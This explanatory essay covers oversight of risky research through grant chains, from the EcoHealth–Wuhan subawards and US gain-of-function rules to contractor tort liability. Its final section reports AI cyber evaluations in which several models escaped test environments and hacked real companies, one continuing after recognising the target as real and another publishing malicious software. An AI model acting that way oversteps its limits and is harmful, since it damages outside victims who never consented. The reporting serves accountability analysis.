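HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023, after it failed to respond to the department's notice. The ban probably cost the institute little, because NIH had already ended its subaward.

In April 2023 NIH extended EcoHealth's coronavirus grant to 2027, with tighter conditions and without the Wuhan institute. In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth from all federal funding, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth until May 2029. Such bans, known as debarments, usually last no more than three years.

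EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak earlier that month. It had also rewritten its policies on subawards, offered to accept an independent monitor, and promised not to carry out or fund research that recombines viruses. The HHS official who decided the case replied that the changes had come too late for him to believe in them. That argument is somewhat awkward, because debarment is supposed to protect the government from future risk, not punish past conduct. But he had a fair reason for distrust, because EcoHealth was still repeating its account of the lockout after NIH's logs had contradicted it.

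NIH fully accepted most of the recommendations it received. One was to define "immediate notification". The organisations that had received the money faced heavier consequences than NIH did, as they would under the penalties in the July 2026 policy.

### How a second-tier recipient drops out of view

The Wuhan institute received American money from sources other than EcoHealth's NIH subaward, at least one of them larger. GAO traced federal funds that went to three Chinese institutions from 2014 to 2021 and found three routes to the Wuhan institute.

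| Route to the Wuhan institute | Tier | Amount paid | Public report required |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, then EcoHealth | First | $598,611 | Yes |
| US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the University of California, Davis, then EcoHealth | Second | $815,109 | No |
| NIH, then the University of California, Irvine | First | $0, because the university suspended the subaward | Yes |

Recipients had to report first-tier subawards of $25,000 or more ($30,000 from November 2020), and the reports appeared on the public website USAspending.gov. Recipients did not have to report smaller subawards or any below the first tier. About 58% of the money the Wuhan institute received was therefore outside the public reporting system, and GAO found it only by interviewing EcoHealth. A search before July 2020 would also have missed the NIH money, because EcoHealth had not yet reported its subawards.

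The institute's position in the chain of grants determined what the public could see, regardless of how dangerous the work was. The unreported USAID money paid mainly for testing animal and human samples for viruses, while the chimera experiments were part of the NIH project, which EcoHealth should have reported. Requiring disclosure of hazardous work at every tier would reveal more important information than a rule based on the size of the first payment.

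A recipient's name can also obscure its parent organization. Two of the subawards that GAO found went to the Beijing Institute of Microbiology and Epidemiology, which is part of China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. GAO confirmed the connection through addresses and other sources. Duke University's export control office had reviewed and approved Duke's subaward to the institute, partly because the institute was not on any American restricted list at the time. The Commerce Department listed the academy and 11 of its units in December 2021, after the project had ended.

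In June 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department also did not know the full extent of its funding for Chinese laboratories, or for foreign research on enhancing pathogens with pandemic potential, because its systems for tracking grants and contracts were too limited. The department therefore could not give Congress a reliable total, though this is not evidence that large sums went to such work.

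Agencies can look further down the chain if they choose to. To avoid supporting terrorism, USAID required its own staff to vet certain foreign organisations before they received subawards for projects in the West Bank and Gaza. The lack of a direct relationship between an agency and a subrecipient is therefore partly a matter of policy. With vetting, USAID would at least have known who was in a laboratory, though not what happened there years later.

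### The stricter rule for research on people

Under 2008 guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office for Human Research Protections, an institution that receives an HHS award directly for research on people is normally "engaged" in that research, even if another institution's staff carry out every procedure. An engaged institution must give the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules for protecting subjects, and must ensure that an ethics board reviews the study. It may rely on another institution's board, but it cannot disclaim responsibility for the research.

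Under EcoHealth's coronavirus grant, NIH required advance approval to protect people who gave blood samples, but relied on later reporting to protect the public from chimeric viruses. Reviewers had concerns about the original application, so NIH barred EcoHealth from spending money on human subjects until NIH had approved the arrangements. NIH let the chimera work go ahead after reviewing EcoHealth's written explanation, and asked to be told of any unexpected growth.

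Extending the idea of engagement to dangerous pathogens would be sensible. The direct recipient would have to show that a competent safety committee had approved each hazardous experiment, wherever it took place. NIH's grant rules already require a recipient to play a substantive part in the research and not act merely as a conduit for funds, but they do not make the recipient answerable for safety as specifically as this would.

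However, the rule applies automatically only to the direct recipient, so an institution in the middle of the chain that only passed money on would not usually count as engaged. It covers federally supported research and certain privately funded studies, such as trials of new drugs, but not everything a private sponsor might do. It also would not have made the notebooks available. Its main benefit would be to make a recipient examine the experiments more closely before paying for them.

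### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules on two kinds of research: work that someone could readily misuse to cause harm, and work expected to make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous. Institutions were to identify both kinds, and the federal department funding a proposal of the second kind would have to review it. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

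President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. It directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. Agencies also had to suspend such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready, which was supposed to take 120 days. Under the order, the government may treat a violation by an individual grant recipient as a violation by that person's employer, which would prevent an institution from escaping the consequences by blaming a single scientist.

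A few days earlier, on 1 May 2025, NIH had announced that it would stop making awards that included foreign subawards until it had a new award structure. Under that structure, a foreign partner receives its own award from NIH, linked to the main one. NIH can then see what it pays each partner, demand records directly from the partner and cut off the partner's money without going through an American institution.

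This corrects the weakness the auditors described, but it transfers a great deal of supervision to NIH, which took almost two years to ask for one late report. An American scientist who visits a foreign laboratory every year may also understand its work better than an NIH grants officer. The change will improve oversight only if NIH has enough staff to use its new powers and the American partner remains responsible for what it sees.

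The policy the order called for came in July 2026, more than ten months late. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that it replaced the 2024 policy and moved away from lists of particular pathogens, so it could now cover research on any biological agent. Institutions must assess all their proposed and current life sciences research, including work that nobody had thought risky. Anyone who falsely certifies compliance could be sued under the False Claims Act, which prohibits obtaining government money by deception.

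The policy is strictest about foreign research. It bars federal funding for life sciences research that involves a country, institution or person of concern. For research elsewhere abroad that could threaten public health or security, funding depends on an assessment of the threat and of the foreign institution's ability to oversee the work. A new subaward to the Wuhan institute would almost certainly be barred, however many intermediaries the money passed through. The drawback is that scientists who want to know which viruses are circulating in Chinese bats will find it much harder to work with the people best placed to collect them.

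### Researchers' objections

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes American scientists' reactions to new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls on such research, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict because so much depends on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was harsher, saying its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease.

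The projects already on hold give some support to these worries. The government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with altering a pathogen. A treatment-resistant strain of tuberculosis would be a serious danger, so some of the pauses may be justified, but given how many there were, the government seems to have included too much research.

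In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, defends the policy's flexibility. He argues that no list can anticipate everything biologists will try, so officials have to judge doubtful cases individually. He is right about lists, but Lipsitch's objection is also sound, because researchers need to know before starting an experiment whether it is allowed.

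Vague rules cause especially serious trouble when money passes through several institutions. An American university can ask its funding agency what a phrase means, but a subrecipient abroad has only the wording of its agreement. EcoHealth and NIH could not agree on what "immediately" required, a simpler term than "significant negative societal consequences". If the agencies' guidance does not include worked examples, each pass-through entity will have to write its own interpretation into its subawards.

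Wain-Hobson also welcomes the policy's placing responsibility on the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. This makes sense when that person runs the laboratory. On the coronavirus grant, however, the principal investigator was Daszak, who was based in New York and relied on colleagues in Wuhan to tell him what their experiments had shown. For research done through subawards, the scientist in charge at each laboratory should also have to report dangerous results directly to the agency.

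### Privately funded work

Under the new policy, according to Mondaq, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also monitor certain research that has other sponsors. A large American university might therefore have to examine a risky experiment that a foundation paid for. The policy would not cover a company that did the same experiment in its own laboratory without federal money.

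Executive Order 14292 called for a strategy to deal with this gap, but 虎嗅网 notes that the administration's planned legislation would need congressional approval. Until Congress acts, a sponsor that cannot get federal money for an experiment may still be able to pay a private laboratory to do it. Few sponsors are likely to do so, because most academic virology depends on public grants, but those that did would move the work from institutions that must report it to ones that don't have to.

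## Who is liable when a contractor's dangerous work causes harm

A private laboratory that takes no federal money avoids most of the grant rules, but it remains subject to tort law, which lets people sue for injuries that others wrongfully cause. Someone who caught a virus from the laboratory could sue it. The sponsor wanted the work done and may have more money, but it is harder to sue because in England, the United States and other common-law countries, a client is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence.

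### The client's ordinary protection

Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employers themselves were careful. This rule, called vicarious liability, does not normally extend to independent contractors, who run their own businesses and decide how to do the job. For example, a householder who hires an electrician cannot check the wiring, and the electrician can buy insurance and include the cost in the price. The same reasoning applies to a university that hires engineers to train a model it could not train itself. That reasoning is less convincing if the engineers' firm is too small to pay for the harm it could do.

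The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the exceptions in its Restatements of Torts, which summarize the common law. American courts often follow the Restatements but do not have to.

Under two of the exceptions, the client is liable for its own carelessness. A client is liable for negligent selection if it hires a contractor that it should have known was unfit for the work, and the unfitness causes the harm. In the invented chain, the university could be liable if it had known of the firm's poor security record. A client that retains control over part of the work must also use that control carefully. Asking for progress reports does not count as retaining control, but a university that told the firm where to store the model would have to choose the place with reasonable care.

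Because a client is more likely to be liable if it controls the work, it has a reason to stay out of the details, much as a state does under Article 8. This is harmful when the client understands the danger better than the contractor. Liability for negligently selecting a contractor only partly corrects the problem, since a client can choose a reputable firm and then ask no questions about the work.

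A client with a non-delegable duty has to pay if its contractor does the work negligently, even if the client was not careless itself. Some of these duties come from statutes. Others arise because the work carries a special risk that calls for special precautions, or because the client has taken a vulnerable person into its care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school could owe such a duty to a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor. By that reasoning, a hospital that let an outside firm experiment on its patients would have difficulty avoiding liability by blaming the firm. A stranger who caught an escaped virus could not rely on the same reasoning, because they would have no such relationship with the sponsor.

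The remaining exception covers abnormally dangerous activities. Under the current Restatement, a client that knows or should know that the work involves such an activity is liable for the resulting physical harm, even if the contractor was careful. This is the most useful exception for victims of dangerous research.

### Rylands and the duty to contain

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, had a reservoir built near his mill. He left the work to an engineer and contractors, who came across old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When they filled the reservoir, the water burst through the shafts and flooded a mine belonging to Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not known about the shafts, and nobody showed that he had been careless.

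The House of Lords nevertheless held him liable in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). It approved the principle, stated by Mr Justice Blackburn in the court below, that anyone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril. Lord Cairns added that the principle applies only to "non-natural" uses of land. Rylands could not avoid liability by blaming his contractors, because the duty to contain the water was his.

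English courts have since narrowed the rule. The defendant must have been able to foresee the type of damage, and the use of the land must be extraordinary and unusually dangerous. The rule now protects interests in land, so it does not cover personal injury. If a virus escaped from a laboratory, a farmer whose cattle died might be able to rely on the rule, but a villager who fell ill would have to prove negligence. A defendant can also escape liability if the harm was caused by a stranger whose actions it could not control. That defence would matter if someone broke into the laboratory and took the virus.

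Courts have applied these limits in two foot-and-mouth cases. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), the judge assumed that the virus had escaped from the institute and infected cattle nearby. He still ruled against auctioneers who had lost business when the authorities closed the markets, because they had suffered only financial loss and had no interest in the land the virus had reached. In 2007 the virus escaped from the same site, Pirbright in Surrey. A publicly funded institute and a private vaccine maker shared the site's leaking drains, and investigators could not establish which of them the virus had come from. Farmers whose own animals had stayed healthy lost a similar claim in 2009. Most people harmed by a laboratory accident may therefore recover nothing, even if investigators trace it to a single site.

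### How courts recognise an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts developed the idea behind *Rylands* into a broader form of strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, which does cover personal injury. Many still use the second Restatement's six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm would be;
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk;
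- how common the activity is;
- whether the place is suitable for it;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

The third Restatement reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example, because flying debris and shock waves can injure people however carefully the crew works.

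Whether reasonable care could have prevented the harm often decides the case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer, which had shipped the chemical, strictly liable, because care in maintaining and handling the car could have prevented the leak. He stressed that strict liability requires the activity, not just the substance, to be abnormally dangerous.

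On this reasoning, the leak in the invented chain looks like ordinary negligence. The firm left its storage open, and a competent engineer could have closed it. Strict liability mainly covers harm an activity causes without anyone intending it, whereas the model would do physical harm only if a stranger chose to misuse it. A victim would probably have to rely on negligent selection or show that the university had retained control of the storage.

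An experiment to make a bird influenza virus spread between people is a much stronger candidate for strict liability. Few laboratories do such work, and even a low probability of escape can be a highly significant risk when the result might be a pandemic. Defenders of the research could answer that reasonable care means modern containment, which leaves very little risk. They could also point to the research's value for vaccines, although the third Restatement's test does not include social value. Courts have rarely had to decide the question. Strict liability seems right because the remaining risk falls on people who have no say in the experiment and cannot judge the containment.

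But strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. A claimant must still show that the virus came from that laboratory, and the missing notebooks from Wuhan would have mattered to that question. The rule also applies only if the sponsor hired somebody to do the work. A foundation that supports a scientist's own project may be a donor rather than a client, and a court might then find that the foundation had no contractor and so is not liable under this rule.

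### When the sponsor is a government

Governments have additional protection. The United States can be sued in tort only where Congress has allowed it, mainly in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act covers negligence by federal employees but excludes contractors. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the US Supreme Court applied the exclusion to a community agency funded by federal grants, because the government set detailed grant conditions but did not supervise the agency's day-to-day operations.

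Injured people cannot rely on strict liability either. *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) held that the Act requires a negligent or wrongful act, so the government was not liable for property damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom merely because the flight was dangerous. The Act also keeps the government immune for policy choices, which would ordinarily include deciding to fund a study. A federal agency in the ministry's place would therefore avoid liability under the exception that best fits dangerous research, even if it clearly knew what work it was paying for.

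Victims then turn to the contractor, which may argue that it only did what the government wanted. The classic case is *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes on the Missouri River under a federal contract, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court ruled for the company because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had done it as instructed. The family could still seek compensation from the government for taking its property, but a person with an ordinary physical injury would not have that remedy.

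*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed during training. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Court held that federal law protects a supplier from a claim of defective design if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved precise specifications.
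2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in the specifications that it knew of and the government did not.

The third condition is valuable for dangerous work because it rewards a contractor for reporting dangers to the government. If the firm in the example were building equipment to a federal design and hid an alarming test result, it would lose this defence.

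*Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) concerned recruiting texts that a contractor arranged to send for the US Navy. The Navy wanted the texts to go only to people who had agreed to receive them, but José Gomez said he had not agreed. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor cannot share the government's immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

### The two rulings of 2026

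In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected companies' frequent claim that *Yearsley* is an immunity, which would spare them a trial as well as a judgment. GEO ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado under a federal contract. It made detainees clean the common areas without pay, under threat of punishments as severe as 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued for forced labour and unjust enrichment. A trial judge found that the contract had not required GEO to adopt these policies, and GEO tried to appeal immediately.

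All nine justices agreed that the contractor's appeal had to wait until the end of the case. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that an immunity protects a defendant whether or not it broke the law, while *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. A contractor loses that protection if it exceeds its authority or if the authority was itself illegal. Justice Samuel Alito thought this distinction too simple, since the immunity of individual officials also often depends on whether they broke the law. He reached the same result because he saw no public interest important enough to justify an early appeal.

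The ruling concerns timing, which affects what outsiders learn. A contractor with an immunity can stop a case before anyone sees its files. One with only a defence may first have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so a claimant can find out what the government authorised. The part about illegal authority could also matter for secret research, because a contractor that built a biological weapon for a federal agency could not rely on the agency's orders if the project was unlawful.

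The other ruling concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The US Army had hired Fluor to provide services at the base, and a Fluor subcontractor had hired Ahmad Nayeb to work in the vehicle yard. Nayeb was a Taliban operative. The Army had screened him, knew he had once been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway under a policy of employing Afghans. In November 2016 he set off a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered permanent brain injuries.

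Army investigators put most of the blame on Fluor. Fluor's contract made it responsible for supervising subcontractors' staff, and base rules required an escort for Nayeb whenever he left his work site. Fluor relied on a sign-out sheet kept by another Afghan employee. Nayeb went unnoticed for nearly an hour. He had made the bomb with borrowed tools that he did not need for his job.

Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts ruled that federal law blocked the suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone. On 22 April the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the claimant complains of. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to leave them unsupervised. Thomas compared the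 case to an example in *Boyle* where the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling power but not its construction, so the maker can satisfy the contract and still obey a state's safety law.

Alito, dissenting, objected that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army. A jury might then have to judge the Army's decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base, after lawyers had questioned commanders and demanded sensitive papers. This is a real problem, and any trial over secret weapons research would raise it too. But the majority's rule is preferable for a contractor that broke its instructions, because under the dissent's rule Hencely could sue neither the Army nor the company that the Army blamed. The Court did not find Fluor legally negligent, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

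Together, the two rulings make the contract the main evidence of who is liable. If the sponsor asks for a result and lets the performer choose the method, the performer is liable. If the sponsor specifies a dangerous method, the performer may escape liability while the sponsor remains immune, which leaves the victim with nobody to sue.

### The Guatemala experiments

Between 1946 and 1948, US Public Health Service doctors deliberately exposed about 1,300 people in Guatemala to sexually transmitted infections (syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid) without their informed consent. They included prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients. The Public Health Service funded the experiments through a grant to the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, an international health body. The doctor in charge, John Cutler, was a Public Health Service officer assigned to the Bureau. The experiments became public in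 2010, after the historian Susan Reverby found Cutler's papers in a university archive, and the US government apologised.

In *Garcia v. Sebelius*, victims of the experiments and their relatives sued American officials. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in June 2012. The United States had not denied its role in the experiments, but the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising in a foreign country. The Supreme Court had held in 2004 that this exclusion covers every injury suffered abroad, even if officials planned the act in the United States. An American agency that funds dangerous work overseas is therefore better protected from victims' lawsuits than one that funds the same work at home.

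Hundreds of victims and relatives then sued private institutions in 2015, seeking $1 billion from Johns Hopkins University, the Rockefeller Foundation and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb. They argued that doctors linked to Johns Hopkins and the foundation had sat on the government committees that approved the grant, and that predecessors of the drug company had supplied penicillin. Johns Hopkins answered that it had not started, paid for, directed or conducted the study, and that its professors had advised the government as experts.

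The case therefore depended on whose act the experiments were. This was difficult to settle for Fred Soper, who became director of the Bureau in 1947 while the Rockefeller Foundation was still paying his salary. The claimants treated him as acting for the foundation, but a person on loan may be acting for the organisation he has joined. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland let the case continue, but in 2022 the court gave judgment for the defendants without a trial. The federal appeals court for the region, the Fourth Circuit, upheld the judgment for the foundation in 2024.

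It would be unfair to make a university liable for everything its professors do on government committees, since the university neither sees the papers nor votes. But no court awarded the victims compensation, even though the study's sponsor, intermediary and doctor in charge were all known. Each body the victims could sue was able to say that the people involved had been working for another one.

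### Abu Ghraib and the verdict against CACI

For a time, *Al Shimari v. CACI* seemed to show that a contractor could not give that answer. In 2003 the US military was short of interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, so the government hired CACI, a Virginia company, through a Department of the Interior contracting officer in Arizona. CACI's interrogators formally took orders from the Army, but the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (12 March 2026) described a "command vacuum" in practice. CACI employees told military police to abuse detainees before interrogations, and the company did not intervene after reports of abuse reached its headquarters in October 2003.

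Three Iraqi men whom the military police had abused sued CACI in 2008. They argued that its interrogators had conspired with the soldiers, and that CACI was liable for its employees' actions. They did not claim that CACI's staff had touched them. They later dropped their ordinary tort claims and relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. In November 2024 a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million.

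CACI argued on appeal that it shared the government's immunity. The judges replied that working under the "thematic umbrella" of a contract was not enough, and that CACI had not even claimed that the Army authorised the specific abuse. CACI also argued that its interrogators had effectively been the Army's employees, an argument that a lender of staff could also make in the Guatemala case. The court rejected this too when it upheld the verdict. Such an argument depends on evidence of who actually gave the orders, which organisation charts could not settle.

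Less than six months after the detainees' victory, on 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute. It allowed suits only for the three offences recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. CACI (2026) told the Fourth Circuit that this ruling ended the case. The detainees replied that their treatment corresponded to piracy. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they argued that CACI had sought profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authority and outside any foreign sovereign's jurisdiction.

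On 28 August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. In a separate opinion, Judge Marvin Quattlebaum responded to the comparison with piracy by noting that piracy means robbery at sea. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so it does not itself prevent another suit, but the men would need a different legal basis and would probably face time limits after more than twenty years. On 30 November they asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them. Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'* reports that CACI has denied any wrongdoing.

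The case against CACI failed because, after *Cisco*, the claimants no longer had a law to sue under. *Cisco* did not decide that CACI was innocent, and the appeals court retracted its reasoning about contractors without finding it wrong. The Guatemalan claims against private institutions relied on the same statute, so they would now fail before a court considered whose act the experiments were. Foreign victims of American research will have to rely on state law or the law of their own country. *Hencely* makes that somewhat easier when a military contractor has ignored its instructions.

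### What indemnities and insurance change

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The firm in the example might promise to reimburse the university for any damages arising from the model. This decides which of them finally bears the cost, but it does not bind the victim, who can still sue either one. The university also has to bear whatever the firm cannot pay.

Suppose the leak causes $100 million of harm, and the firm has $5 million in assets and $20 million in insurance. If the firm alone is liable, $75 million goes unpaid. If the university is also liable because it chose the firm carelessly, it may have to pay the $75 million, and the firm's indemnity will be worthless. A sponsor that wants protection has to check the firm's finances before the work starts, and victims are better off if the law gives sponsors a reason to check.

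Insurance provides money to pay claims, and an insurer may demand safer storage before it agrees to a policy. English judges have treated a contractor's insurance as evidence of its competence. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), a club was liable to a man injured in a fireworks display partly because it had hired an uninsured team without proper checks. But policies have limits and exclusions, and they seldom cover deliberate wrongdoing. Insurers can price the risk of many separate laboratory fires much more easily than the risk of one pandemic, so cover is likely to be most limited for the worst outcomes.

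Governments can take on risks that insurers refuse. A 1958 statute allows some American agencies to indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work. The Supreme Court noted in *Hencely* that Congress has also expressly protected contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme from suits. Such schemes are defensible if victims can claim from the government instead, but otherwise they protect everyone in the contracting chain and leave the victims outside it unprotected.

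A contractor cannot assume that the government will reimburse it. CACI asked the courts to make the United States cover any damages it had to pay. The trial judge held that CACI had given up that claim in an earlier settlement with the government. In March the Fourth Circuit instead rejected the claim on grounds of sovereign immunity. In August it dismissed the claim as moot because CACI no longer owed anything.

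Indemnities and insurance policies do not change who did what or protect anyone from prosecution. They can make it less likely that anyone explains what happened, because an insurer that controls the defence may prefer to settle quietly, as the United States did with Val Orlikow and Cameron's other patients. A sponsor that cares about accountability should therefore require its contractors to preserve records and report accidents whether or not anyone sues.

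| Claimant | Defendant | Main obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher, a mine operator | Rylands, who commissioned the reservoir | The contractors had been careless, not Rylands | Fletcher won in 1868 |
| The Yearsley family | River contractor | The government had authorised the work | The contractor won in 1940 |
| Father of the drowned pilot | Helicopter maker | The government had specified the hatch | The Supreme Court set three conditions in 1988 and sent the case back |
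| Gomez | Campbell-Ewald | The company claimed the Navy's immunity | The Supreme Court rejected the immunity in 2016 |
| Menocal and other detainees | GEO Group | *Yearsley* | GEO must wait until after trial to appeal; liability undecided in the 2026 ruling |
| Hencely | Fluor | War-zone work under military command | The Supreme Court removed the obstacle in 2026; negligence still to be decided |
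| Guatemalan victims and relatives | American officials | The injuries occurred abroad | A judge dismissed the suit in 2012 |
| Guatemalan victims and relatives | Johns Hopkins, Rockefeller Foundation, Bristol-Myers Squibb | Whose act the experiments were | The defendants won in 2022; an appeal against the foundation failed in 2024 |
| Al Shimari and two others | CACI | *Cisco* removed the legal basis for the claim | The Fourth Circuit overturned the $42 million award in August 2026; the men petitioned the Supreme Court in November |
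| CACI | United States | Sovereign immunity | The claim became moot in August 2026 |

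## AI companies and the firms that test their models

Companies that train AI models, called developers here, also pay outside firms to do dangerous work, including testing whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026 it emerged that models from four developers had broken into real organisations during such tests. All four had hired the same testing firm, Irregular. The victims had no contract with Irregular or the developers, and nobody had asked for their consent.

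### Why a test can do harm

A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of information, the "flag", on a simulated network and instructs the model to break in and find it. The model works alone, for up to 34 hours in the runs described below. Testers often switch off the classifiers, the filters that block requests for cyberattacks in the public version, to measure the model's underlying ability. Such a test is dangerous-capability research because the model actually attempts attacks, and the boundary of the simulated network is the main thing keeping them from reaching outsiders.

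Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cyber tests are unusually likely to go wrong because they reward persistence and finding ways round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a series of 10,000 independent runs would still have about a 63% chance of at least one incident.

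Developers run many tests themselves, but outside firms can offer more varied scenarios and a judgement from people who did not train the model. These firms often work to short deadlines, which leave little time to check that every test environment is closed. Irregular, one such firm, said it typically had 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, and that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations.

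### Irregular's tests of Claude

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its tests and broken into another company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six of them. All three involved test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open.

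In the most damaging incident, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library used by programmers. It was available for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose systems the model then entered. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, whereas Opus 4.7 had also identified its target as real but continued.

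Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the victims, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking, but the earliest incident dated from April.

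In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, earlier than the other three. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. The same kind of fault had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months.

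### Irregular's other customers

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test. According to OpenAI (2026), a model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular. Google said Gemini ended each intrusion after determining that the systems belonged to a real company (Willison, 2026).

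When Irregular published its own account in August, it said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet confirmed its incidents. Irregular may not have known about them or may not have counted Google as relevant. It had already declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

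A testing firm normally owes its clients confidentiality, so Irregular had a fair reason to let each of them speak first. But the public then learned of the problem one company at a time, and outsiders could not tell how many victims there were.

### Who was at fault

The companies gave different accounts of the cause. Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, while Meta blamed Irregular alone. Irregular attributed the matching name to "human oversight" and said internet access was "unintentionally made available". It also promised to agree each test's set-up more clearly with customers to prevent "future misunderstandings", which suggests it thought the customers had been partly confused too.

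The problem affected four customers, so a misunderstanding with Anthropic alone cannot explain it. Irregular ran the environments and was best placed to check whether they were connected to the internet. It also chose the fictional company's name. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures".

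The two companies may still have misunderstood each other. Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. If Irregular's engineers thought a test was supposed to be connected, and Anthropic's staff wrote instructions assuming it was closed, the two groups could have produced a dangerous test even though each did its own job correctly. A specification written before the test would help show whether this happened.

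Either way, the developers could have checked. Anthropic supplied a model without its usual safeguards and relied largely on how the environment was configured to contain it. It generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests were over. It has since admitted that its security work that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". This was negligence rather than wilful ignorance, since there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic suspected a problem and chose not to look.

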